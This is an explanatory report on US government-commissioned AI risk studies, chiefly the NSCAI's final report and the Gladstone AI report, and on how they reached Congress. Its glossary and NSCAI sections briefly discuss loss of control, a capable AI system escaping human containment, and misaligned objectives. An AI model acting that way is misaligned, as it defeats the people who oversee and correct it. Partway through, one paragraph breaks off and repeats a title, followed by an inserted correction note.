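# The Gladstone AI Report and Other Government-Commissioned AI Risk Studies in Congress

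## Who studies AI risk for Congress, and on whose orders?

Since 2018 the United States government has bought, or ordered by law, studies of the dangers that advanced artificial intelligence may pose. Two are much better known than the rest. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body created by Congress, published its final report in March 2021. Gladstone AI, a private company, finished its action plan for the State Department, usually called the Gladstone report, in February 2024. Federal departments have written shorter studies, and a House task force on AI published a report in December 2024. Two permanent agencies that work for Congress, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), write on the subject continuously. None of these groups can regulate AI companies, but they write for people who can, or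 who could by passing a law.

The term "government reports", which people often use for all of these studies, applies only loosely. A study can reach legislators by at least five routes, and the route affects a good deal how independent its author is and how strong a claim the author has to a response.

| Route | Who chooses the authors | Who approves the text | May it recommend policy? | Must anyone respond? |
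|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission (the NSCAI) | Mostly congressional leaders, sometimes with cabinet secretaries | The commissioners | Yes | No, unless Congress adds a duty by law |
| Contractor study (the Gladstone report) | The agency picks the contractor, who supplies the writers | The contractor answers for the contents; the agency reviews them | Yes | No |
| Report required of an agency | The head of the agency | The head of the agency | Yes, and the law often asks for it | Usually not |
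| Support agency (CRS, GAO) | The agency's own managers | The agency | GAO yes, CRS no | Agencies must answer GAO's recommendations; nobody must answer CRS |
| Members' own task force | Party leaders or committee chairs | The members | Yes | No |

### Commissions

No statute defines a congressional commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines it as an independent body of several members that Congress establishes for a limited time, to advise or to commemorate. Legislators must appoint at least some of the members, and the body must report to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, the vast majority of them to study a policy problem or investigate an event. A body's name does not reliably show whether it qualifies. Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee by statute,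 but it does not qualify because the secretary of commerce appoints its members, according to the text in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021).

Congress appointed twelve of the NSCAI's fifteen commissioners, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, the news site HSToday reported. The law that founded the commission placed it "in the executive branch." In a signing statement from the White House (2018), President Trump welcomed the commission but objected that, under the Constitution, a body cannot sit in that branch if legislators choose most of its members. He said his administration would treat it as an independent entity. The NSCAI's findings were therefore formally those of its fifteen commissioners, not of the administration or Congress.

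Commissioners can be very specific about what they want. The NSCAI (2020) attached draft legislative language and a funding table to its first-quarter recommendations, which spared a willing legislator much of the drafting. But a commission's recommendations are normally only advisory, and in most cases Congress need not even reply. Congress has sometimes given commissions more power than the NSCAI had. In five rounds of military base closures, a commission's list took effect once the president had approved it, unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting the whole list.

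Congress added a weaker duty after the NSCAI finished. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, reproduced in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, required the secretary of defense to report annually for two years on the NSCAI's recommendations about his department. For each recommendation, he had to give a plan and timeline, explain why he would not carry it out, or show that the department was already doing it. Section 247 did not require Congress to respond in the same way to the recommendations that needed legislation.

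Critics have long suspected that legislators use commissions to take credit for tackling a difficult subject while leaving commissioners to take the blame if the answer is unpopular. The Congressional Research Service also records complaints that commissions are expensive, costing from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, and that commissioners have agendas of their own. Supporters argue that commissions offer expertise and time, and that some problems fit no single committee. AI is such a problem because it bears on defense, commerce and intelligence, but that is no evidence that legislators will act on a commission's advice.

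### "Commissioned by" and "the view of"

A contractor study stands further from official policy. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) put a disclaimer on the first page of the Gladstone report, formally titled *Defense in Depth*. They described the report as "produced for review by" the State Department, took responsibility for its contents, and stated that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. This is blunter than the usual statement that an author's views do "not necessarily" reflect the client's.

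The disclaimer establishes only that the report's claims are its authors' and not the State Department's. A headline saying "the State Department warns" is therefore false, because the department only commissioned the report. The disclaimer also doesn't show that the department examined the findings and rejected them, since an agency can pay for advice without committing to a position. Readers have to judge the claims by the authors' evidence, not by who commissioned the report.

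The State Department, not Congress, commissioned the study. Even so, one of the plan's five parts consists of steps for Congress. These include its most far-reaching domestic measures, such as a new regulatory agency with licensing powers and criminal and civil liability. Harris and colleagues assigned the steps for the next one to three years to the executive branch and scheduled those for Congress four or more years out.

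### Reports that agencies must write

A report that the law requires an agency to write is the nearest thing to an official view. Under the legal definition given by the GPO (2024), the government's publishing office, a "congressionally mandated report" is one that a statute requires a federal agency to submit to either chamber of Congress or to one of its committees. Usually a named official, most often a cabinet secretary, has to submit the report, which then represents the department's view.

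Congress can use this route and a commission at the same time. When it created the NSCAI, it used the same law to tell a senior Defense Department official to complete a study of past and future advances in AI within a year, as the technology-law blog Inside Global Tech (2018) noted. Legislators thus ordered both an internal and an outside study of much the same subject. A president can also require a study from an agency through an executive order, in which case the agency answers to the White House. Legislators see the result if the order provides for it or if someone publishes it.

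A request from Congress binds an agency if it is written into a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*, requests in committee reports (the explanatory documents that accompany bills) are not binding, although agencies often comply to stay on good terms with the committee.

Even when a report is legally required, it is hard to check whether the agency has complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) points out that nobody has a complete inventory of the reports Congress has required or received, so it can be difficult to tell whether an agency delivered one. Some reports contain less than the law required. Congress occasionally requires the agency to send its report to the head of GAO as well, who must then assess it. This seems a sensible precaution when a department is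 describing risks in its own programs.

### The support agencies, and one that closed

Unlike the other authors, CRS and GAO are permanent institutions. GAO audits and evaluates federal programs when a statute requires it or when a committee or individual member requests it. It also makes recommendations, and federal law requires agency heads to tell Congress in writing what their agencies have done about them. CRS analysts set out options and leave the choice to the reader.

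Congress once had its own agency for studying new technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it established in 1972 to give legislators early indications of those technologies' good and bad effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and the director, who had no vote. A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. In a little over two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products, which its designers meant to inform debate without recommending specific policies.

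Admirers found the work authoritative. Critics found it slow for the pace of legislation, and some saw bias in it, but their central charge was duplication. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account from the time of the dispute, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that CRS could *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*

[The paragraph above went wrong in its last sentence; the next one replaces it.]

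Admirers considered the office's work authoritative, but critics said it was too slow for legislation, and some thought it was biased. Their main complaint was that it duplicated work other institutions could do. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account from the time of the dispute, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's opinion that CRS could probably pick up many of the office's duties. Others suggested GAO, the National Academies and the universities.

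In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. It never repealed the statute that created OTA, so an appropriation could still bring the office back. The House voted $6.0 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final act included no money for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over part of OTA's work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA's total of 750 products includes many short papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In 2019 GAO opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts and a plan to reach 140, close to the 143 staff that OTA could employ in its last decade. OTA's closure may have made Congress rely more on outside authors when AI arrived, though Congress was using commissions well before 1995.

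### Studies by members themselves

Legislators can also study AI risk themselves, as the House task force did. CRS does not count such groups as commissions because they are not independent of Congress. Some committees hire outside experts instead. In 1995, for example, the Senate Finance Committee set up an advisory commission on the consumer price index, which reported to it the following year. Members who write a report can introduce the bills it recommends, but they also have to consider colleagues and voters, and a bipartisan group tends to publish what both parties can accept.

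### How a defense law orders a study

Congress orders many studies in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Each chamber's armed services committee drafts a version, and each chamber passes its own. Negotiators then settle the differences, both chambers vote on the compromise, and the president signs it. The House approved the compromise for the fiscal 2019 act on July 26, 2018, the Senate approved it on August 1, and the president signed it on August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act*.

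Such a law creates a commission in one numbered section among hundreds. Section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA created the NSCAI, and other sections created commissions on cyberspace and on military aviation safety. Of the nine commissions that CRS lists for 2021 and 2022, seven came from two NDAAs. CRS also found 3,359 reporting requirements in the laws of 2017 and 2018, more than half of them in two NDAAs and two spending laws. Its keyword search will have missed some.

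Congress can also use the NDAA to enforce its requests. The fiscal 2018 act barred the Army from spending more than half of the money for upgrading one type of vehicle until the Army secretary submitted a strategy. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's latest bill would restrict travel by officials until they meet set objectives.

Congress can order a standing group instead of a single report. The compromise text of the fiscal 2026 defense bill required the secretary of defense to set up a committee of senior officers and officials on artificial general intelligence by April 1, 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2025). For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill with a program to report AI incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.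 By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The program will have no legal force until both chambers agree on one text and it becomes law.

### The terms

Five terms recur in these studies, and authors do not always mean the same thing by them.

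**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A frontier system of 2024 may not be one two years later. Harris and colleagues define frontier labs partly by their ambitions, as those whose research aims at artificial general intelligence or could plausibly lead to it.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. The Gladstone AI report defines it more strictly, as a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain, including long-term planning that works in real conditions. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

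**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of events with mass casualties or comparable damage, up to and including human extinction. The Gladstone definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so readers can disagree about which events count.

**Weaponization risk** is the risk that people use AI, whether or not they built it, to carry out catastrophic attacks, such as biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Harris and colleagues worry in particular that someone could steal an advanced model from its American developer and use it against the United States.

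**Loss of control** is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. The Gladstone AI report uses the phrase more narrowly, for a future system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its effects. The report attributes this to a failure of "alignment", the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. A misbehaving system that engineers shut down the next day would not meet the report's definition.

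Unlike weaponization, loss of control can cause harm without anyone intending it. Securing a model's files against theft does little about a system that its own developers cannot control. Harris and colleagues nonetheless treat the two dangers together because, they argue, the spread of advanced AI makes both worse.

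## What did the National Security Commission on AI say the danger was?

The NSCAI concentrated on how people would use AI, above all the Chinese government. In March 2021 its fifteen commissioners told Congress and the president that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, that hostile states, criminals and terrorists would use AI against Americans, and that the government was adopting the technology too slowly to cope. They also thought that AI-enabled weapons might malfunction or accidentally turn a crisis into a war. They barely discussed loss of control in the Gladstone report's sense.

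### The mandate, the members and the method

Congress had pointed the commission in that direction. The NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report lists what section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA told the commission to examine: national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, international trends, investment in research, workforce and training, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. Only the item on military use mentioned risk. That clause, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, covers American and foreign advances in military AI, the laws of war and "escalation dynamics."

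Still, the commissioners could have gone further. The statute's definition of AI, which they reprinted in the NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, includes any system "designed to think or act like a human." The phrase "future evolution of AI" also allowed them to ask what happens if nobody can control such a system.

The commissioners came mostly from the technology industry, research institutes and the defense world.

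| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Serving executives and scientists at large technology companies | Safra Catz (chief executive of Oracle), Andy Jassy (chief executive of Amazon Web Services), Eric Horvitz (chief scientist at Microsoft), Andrew Moore (head of AI at Google Cloud) |
| Former technology executive | Eric Schmidt, the chair (former chief executive of Google) |
| Former officials | Robert Work, the vice chair (deputy secretary of defense), Katharina McFarland (assistant secretary of defense), Mignon Clyburn (Federal Communications Commission) |
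| Technology investors | Chris Darby (chief executive of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies), Gilman Louie (founder of In-Q-Tel) |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Kenneth Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University) |

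The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019. Government departments lent civilian and military staff, and congressional aides worked closely with the commission, according to the NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. By November 2019 the commissioners had heard more than 200 briefings, some classified, and had settled on 27 initial judgments, which they sent to Congress in an interim report.

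The commissioners argued that AI was changing so fast that a single report after two years would come too late to be useful. So they also published an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two further quarterly memorandums, and a series of papers on COVID-19. The July 2020 memorandum proposed 35 actions for Congress and the executive branch. Congress had written some of the earlier recommendations into law before the final report appeared.

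The commissioners released a full draft of their report in January 2021 and approved the final version at a public meeting on March 1. VentureBeat reported that it was 756 pages long. Sixteen chapters set out the main recommendations, and a set of "Blueprints for Action" assigned detailed steps to particular departments. The commission closed on October 1, 2021.

### From China to a spending plan

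The executive summary of the NSCAI's *Final Report* says a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives whoever has it an advantage in business or in war. The commissioners expected the countries that exploited AI first to gain a lead that others would struggle to close.

The commission said China had the money, talent and ambition to surpass the United States in AI within ten years if current trends continued. It saw this as the first threat to American technological predominance since the Second World War. The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) cited the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its support for "national champion" firms such as Huawei and Baidu, and its efforts to get foreign know-how through investment, recruitment and espionage.

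The commissioners also described how a commercial lead could become a political one. A popular online platform collects more data from its users, which improves its algorithms, which attracts more users, until a few companies dominate the market. They argued that if those companies are Chinese, the Chinese government gains access to foreigners' data and a way to pressure other countries.

Much of the argument depends on the forecast about China, which was thinly sourced. In the January draft, the commissioners cited one article, co-written by Schmidt, for the statement that China was already a peer in some areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They cited a ranking by a media company, Tortoise Media, for the statement that China could take the lead within a decade. Their notes on Chinese industrial policy are much fuller. The predicted date also varied by speaker. FedScoop reported that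 Schmidt and other commission leaders thought China was only a few years from overtaking the United States in technical capabilities. The executive summary contains no measure of who leads in AI, so it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast right or wrong.

The argument about attackers depends less on China. AI tools were spreading quickly, often as free software that runs on ordinary hardware, so the commissioners expected criminals, terrorists and small states to use them as well as great powers. They foresaw several kinds of attack:

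- disinformation campaigns, including fake video and audio;
- cyber attacks with malware that changes its form;
- manipulation of individuals, using stolen or purchased data to build profiles of their beliefs and behavior, much as advertisers do;
- cheap armed drones, possibly in swarms.

The commission had a recent case for drones, since Azerbaijan had used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area before they strike) against Armenia in the autumn of 2020. It was extrapolating for most of the other items. It acknowledged that attackers had so far made only limited use of AI and called these uses "the tip of the iceberg."

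The commissioners considered slow adoption of AI a danger in itself. They argued that AI would shrink the time for some military decisions from minutes to seconds, and that human operators could not fend off swarms, missiles or automated cyber attacks at that speed without AI of their own. Defending the country without it would be "an invitation to disaster." In the draft, they wrote that delay would push all the risk onto the next generation of Americans, who would have to use outdated tools against a modern adversary.

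This step is plausible for cyber defense, where an automated system that blocks an attack does little harm if it overreacts. It is harder to accept for weapons, because if both sides hand decisions to machines to match the speed of the other's machines, each side becomes harder to stop in a crisis. The commissioners acknowledged this in another chapter, but they treated it as a risk to manage during adoption rather than a reason to adopt more slowly.

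In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending to follow. They compared the effort to the interstate highways, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars. The commission wanted the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026.

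Schmidt and Work also suggested spending about $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, because a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commission wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. It proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists and a White House council on technology under the vice president. It also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards and give one to everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university, VentureBeat reported.

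### "AI-ready by 2025"

In its best-known phrase, the commission said it wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported on the day of the vote.

For the Pentagon, the phrase covered two sets of tasks. One was to lay the foundations: common digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands software, and faster ways of buying and budgeting for it. In the NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, the infrastructure includes ready-made environments for developing and testing AI, a shared marketplace of data and trained models, and storage and computing from a pool of approved cloud companies. The department would also have to give up some older weapons unsuited to AI-enabled warfare and spend the money on new ones.

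The other set was about how the forces would fight. Commanders would need new operational concepts, a network connecting the services, and systems that worked with those of allies. According to the NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, ordinary service members would need basic digital skills and access to the necessary software.

An AI-ready military was one that could adopt AI quickly and widely. The deadline for becoming AI-ready did not require any particular level of performance or safety. The commissioners let the Pentagon set its own goals for measuring readiness, so it could choose lenient ones and declare success. They thought the greatest obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, not technology. According to VentureBeat, they also looked further ahead, recommending that intelligence agencies seek to fully automate many tasks by 2030.

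### Systems that do not work as designed

In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners listed the faults of the machine learning of the time. Systems absorbed and amplified biases in their training data, and they were so complex that people struggled to interpret them. They did one narrow task and could fail when the data they were used on differed from their training data.

The commissioners called for "justified confidence," meaning that people should trust an AI system only as far as testing and experience warrant. They recommended research into making systems robust and secure against attack, more testing capacity at the Defense Department, research on how people and machines work together, and a senior official responsible for AI in every agency that deals with national security. They also wanted those agencies to let staff report irresponsible uses of AI.

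The commission's main argument for all this was that unreliable systems would hold back adoption. If AI often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt it, operators would not use it, Congress would not pay for it and the public would not support it. That is a sensible argument to make to a defense department, which already wants weapons that work. But it covers only failures that people notice before they rely on a system. It gives no reason to hold back a system that performs well in tests but is dangerous for some other reason.

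### Autonomous weapons

The NSCAI gave the most thought to dangerous machine behavior in chapter 4 of its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The United States and other countries had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many campaigners wanted a treaty against them. The commission opposed a global ban and offered four judgments in support.

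First, the commissioners judged that armed forces could use autonomous weapons in line with international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians in war, as long as the weapons were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorized their use. Once a commander had authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the rest of the sequence itself, and the commander would remain accountable. The commissioners thought a human should check in more often in settings where conditions change quickly, such as a city, than under water or in space.

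The commissioners thought such weapons might even spare civilians. They cited a study of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents where American forces caused civilian casualties. Better recognition software might prevent many of these errors, but the study does not show that the software of 2021 would have made fewer errors in combat. The commissioners claimed only that AI had the potential to do so.

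Second, the commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that American weapons were safe and lawful. A 2012 directive required senior officials to approve any lethal autonomous weapon before it was developed and again before it was fielded.

Third, the commissioners found "little evidence" that America's rivals had equally rigorous procedures. Russia and China had published nothing comparable to the American directive, and Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria. The commissioners also cited a Chinese company's advertisement for a drone that could supposedly carry out lethal strikes on its own. The Syrian case is stronger evidence of carelessness than the lack of published rules, since, as the commissioners noted, any such procedures in Russia and China are secret.

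In its fourth judgment, the commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons, for three main reasons. First, governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Second, nobody could verify compliance, because whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its software, and no state would let foreign inspectors read its weapons' code at short notice. Third, Russia and China would probably sign the treaty and then ignore it, while law-abiding countries would obey it. Also, if some American allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would find it harder to fight together. The commission left room for later limits on specific kinds of weapon if a way to verify them could be found, and it urged the government to fund research on verification.

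The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts these conclusions with the view of human rights and arms control groups, which do not trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war. A critic of the chapter argued on the legal site Just Security that the commission should have looked harder at what unpredictable weapons would do to civilians. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target and so may not know exactly whom it will strike. The two sides disagree chiefly about whether a commander who approves a *type* of target in advance has exercised enough judgment. The commissioners thought that good design and testing could make this acceptable, but their critics doubt that testing can anticipate real battlefield conditions.

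### Accidental escalation

The commission was much more worried about AI weapons than its position on a ban suggests. It warned that they could start or widen a war without anyone intending it. This could happen if a system failed, if two opposing systems interacted in untested ways, or if people and machines misread each other's signals. Faster fighting would also leave less time to calm a crisis.

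The commission's most specific proposal was that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. This was already American policy, so the United States would give up little by saying so. The commissioners hoped the statement would reduce other countries' fear of a sudden automated strike. They had some reason to doubt Russia and China. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to promise an equivalent commitment. The commission still favored using AI in nuclear early warning systems, where it might eliminate false alarms.

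The commissioners rejected a weapons treaty partly because nobody could verify it and because promises from Russia and China would be empty. Yet they recommended asking both countries to pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions, and they admitted that nobody could verify that either. They defended the pledge with the logic of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something risky only for fear that the other will. If each country believed the others kept humans in charge, it would have less reason to automate its own launch decisions, and even an unverifiable promise can strengthen that belief a little. The stronger reason for treating the two cases differently is probably that the United States would be no worse off if other countries broke the nuclear pledge, but if they broke a weapons ban, it would lack weapons that its enemies had.

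The commission also wanted regular talks with Russia and China about AI and crises. The talks might lead to an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships. The three countries might also build in "tripwires" that would stop a conflict from escalating automatically in certain situations. The United States and its allies would write standards for developing and testing AI weapons.

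Finally, the commissioners wanted research into features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a stolen weapon. In *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, a conversation recorded the week the report came out, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher outside the commission, named the spread of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, such as autonomous drones, as one of two big categories of risk from military competition in AI.

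### How much space did AGI and loss of control get?

NSCAI's *The Final Report* says very little about the dangers of AGI, alignment or loss of control. The online edition has a short summary of each of the sixteen chapters, and none of them is devoted to these subjects. The executive summary does not mention them either. The phrase "loss of control" occurs once in chapter 4, in a passage about the theft and spread of weapons, where it refers to the wrong people getting hold of a weapon rather than a system resisting its operators.

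The January draft has one paragraph on AGI in more than 120 pages, in a background chapter on the state of the technology. The commissioners explained that some researchers use the term for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise, and said that more general AI would have enormous effects on the economy, society and security. They described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed" but encouraged the United States to work toward them. They did not discuss what might go wrong. The final report kept an entry under the same heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence."

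The commissioners gave no source for the estimate of decades. It also seems inconsistent with what they wrote two pages earlier in the same draft, that AI is difficult to forecast and that few people five years before would have predicted programs that write almost like humans. If they had applied that caution to AGI, they might at least have asked what the government should do if it arrived sooner.

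The commission had heard from groups that took the alignment problem more seriously. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence answered its call for public comment in September 2020 with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They urged the commission not to focus its thinking on AI solely on great-power competition. The United States should keep its edge, they wrote, but pursuing an advantage could lead to reckless innovation, an arms race, or a "flash war" that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. They also raised the alignment problem in the systems of the day, warning that AI in power grids or nuclear command systems could fail because its objectives did not match human goals.

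The final report partly overlaps with this advice. The commissioners devoted much of chapter 4 to unintended escalation, called for making biosecurity a top priority, and wrote that the pandemic and climate change should broaden the idea of national security. It is unclear whether the comment influenced them, because they had already published papers on the pandemic when they received it. The warning about mismatched objectives does not appear in the executive summary or chapter 4. According to Inside Defense, the commissioners framed most of their findings and recommendations around competition with China.

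### Who could watch the commission at work?

At first the public could see very little of the commission's work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, asked the commission for its records and for information about upcoming meetings. The commission refused, and EPIC sued in September 2019.

EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies. In December 2019 the federal district court in Washington ruled that it covered the NSCAI. The act applies to the executive branch, so it mattered that Congress had placed the commission there, despite President Trump's constitutional objection. The Federal Advisory Committee Act goes further by requiring the bodies it covers to open their meetings and records to the public. In June 2020 the court ruled that the NSCAI had to follow this law too.

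By the end, the commission had a respectable record of openness. In the preface to its report, it said it had held five public meetings, with about fifteen hours of deliberation, all streamed live. It had answered more than two dozen information requests, released more than 2,500 pages and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. The commission presented this as a commitment to transparency and described itself as a federal advisory committee. It did not mention that EPIC had sued it, or that a court had ruled that it must meet the obligations of such a committee.

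Both rulings came after the commissioners had heard their first 200 briefings and settled their 27 initial judgments, which limited what the rulings could achieve. The seven principles the commissioners adopted in the same interim report already included American leadership in AI and the urgent adoption of AI for national security, which became the core of the final report. The public could later watch the commissioners debate and vote on detailed recommendations, and could comment on drafts, but it had much less chance to influence the basic approach.

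### Did the companies write their own order?

The commission's membership raises the suspicion of a conflict of interest, because four commissioners worked for Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google while they helped write a report that urged the government to buy and fund much more AI. All four companies sell cloud computing, which the commission wanted for the Pentagon's new digital infrastructure and for a national network of research computing. Describing AI as a race with China also suits vendors, since it makes delay look dangerous and high spending look prudent.

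The commission took some account of the problem. Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. The two chapters cover the Pentagon's digital foundations and research funding, and in them the commission recommended those cloud services. VentureBeat did not report that Jassy or Catz abstained, although Amazon and Oracle stood to gain from the same recommendations. Abstaining from a vote also doesn't undo any influence a commissioner had during the months of drafting before it.

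The commissioners defended the report by pointing to the range of people behind it. Schmidt said at the final meeting that it distilled the views of "hundreds and hundreds of experts in technology and policy and ethics." In the preface, the commissioners stressed that they had worked across party lines, reached consensus, and consulted civil society as well as companies and government. Schmidt and Work also presented business experience as a qualification, writing that the executives on the commission were the most frustrated by the government's slowness because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

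Consultation is a partial answer at best, because the commissioners still decided which advice to take. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told VentureBeat that the report acknowledged some dangers of AI but should have insisted on civil rights protections before the intelligence agencies and the military deployed it widely. The commissioners did recommend new reports on the civil rights effects of federal AI systems, but they favored speed over requiring protections first.

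Some of the recommendations do not fit the suspicion well. The commissioners argued that the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms threatened American competitiveness, and they wanted public computing resources for advanced research by universities and smaller companies. They also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which cost its American makers sales. Eleven of the fifteen members did not work for the four companies, and all fifteen supported the consensus.

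Congress's instructions explain the race framing more simply than the commissioners' employers do. Congress had asked about competitiveness and technological advantage in section 1051, before anyone joined the commission. The companies are more likely to have influenced the remedies, particularly how much the government should spend and how much of its computing it should buy from commercial suppliers. The commission's advice on those questions would have been more convincing if no likely seller had helped draft it.

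## What did Congress do with the commission's recommendations?

Congress enacted a batch of the NSCAI's recommendations within ten months of receiving them, before the commission had finished its final report. Many of these concerned how the Pentagon organizes and staffs its AI work. Proposals that needed a lot of money or a new institution mostly did worse. Congress turned the safety advice largely into studies and guidance.

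### Writing for the legislative calendar

The commissioners planned their work around the annual NDAA. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), they explained that they issued advice each quarter partly because waiting until March 2021 would miss the 2020 budget season. The memorandum came out shortly after the president's budget request, while Congress was considering bills for fiscal 2021. The commissioners also fitted their requests to the way Congress handles money. Their defense proposals would move funds within the existing total, while the civilian research they wanted would need higher totals from the appropriations process.

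They had attached draft legislative language to that memorandum and did the same with the final report. Simonite (2021) reported in the Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* that the final report came with bills lawmakers could copy and executive orders for the White House.

The commission's draft bills had two well-placed sponsors in Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican. They had led the effort to create the commission and were the senior members of the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled its subject. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told that subcommittee that AI for national security was "a bipartisan topic and priority." In March 2021, Stefanik said she and Langevin had worked many of the recommendations into the previous year's act and would do the same with the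 final report, MeriTalk reported.

The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, said the commissioners would spend their last six months working to get specific proposals into the next NDAA (Defense Daily, *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*). Langevin and Stefanik then secured nearly a dozen amendments in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2022 bill, including some on contracting methods and readiness goals (Defense Daily, *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*).

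So the people who ordered the study also made the most use of it. That probably helped the commission a great deal with recommendations the armed services committees could put in their own bill, but less with those on civilian research budgets or the structure of the White House, where other committees and the president have more say.

### What the first round became

The fiscal 2021 NDAA was the first large test of whether Congress would adopt the commission's recommendations. Congress passed it in December 2020 and completed its override of President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) reviewed all 4,517 pages for its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). The table compares some of the commission's March 2020 requests with the closest provisions in that summary. Stanford HAI did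 not trace each provision to its origin, so some of the matching provisions may owe as much to other people as to the commission.

| What the commission asked for | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|
| A task force and a pilot program for a national AI research resource | Section 5106: a task force to study whether the resource is feasible and write a plan |
| The head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report to the secretary of defense | Section 232: the head reports to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer |
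| A committee on emerging technology, chaired jointly by two senior defense leaders and a senior intelligence official | Section 236: the secretary of defense may set up a committee, which expires in October 2024 |
| An expert body to brief the government on AI ethics | Section 5104: an advisory committee on AI generally, with a subcommittee on law enforcement |
| Better documentation of AI systems, and self-assessments by agencies that buy them | Section 235: the Pentagon assesses whether it can ensure that the AI it buys is ethically developed |

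In most of these rows, Congress adopted a weaker version of the recommendation. It had the director of the Joint AI Center report to a more senior official than before, though one level below the official the commission had recommended. It also made the emerging technology committee optional.

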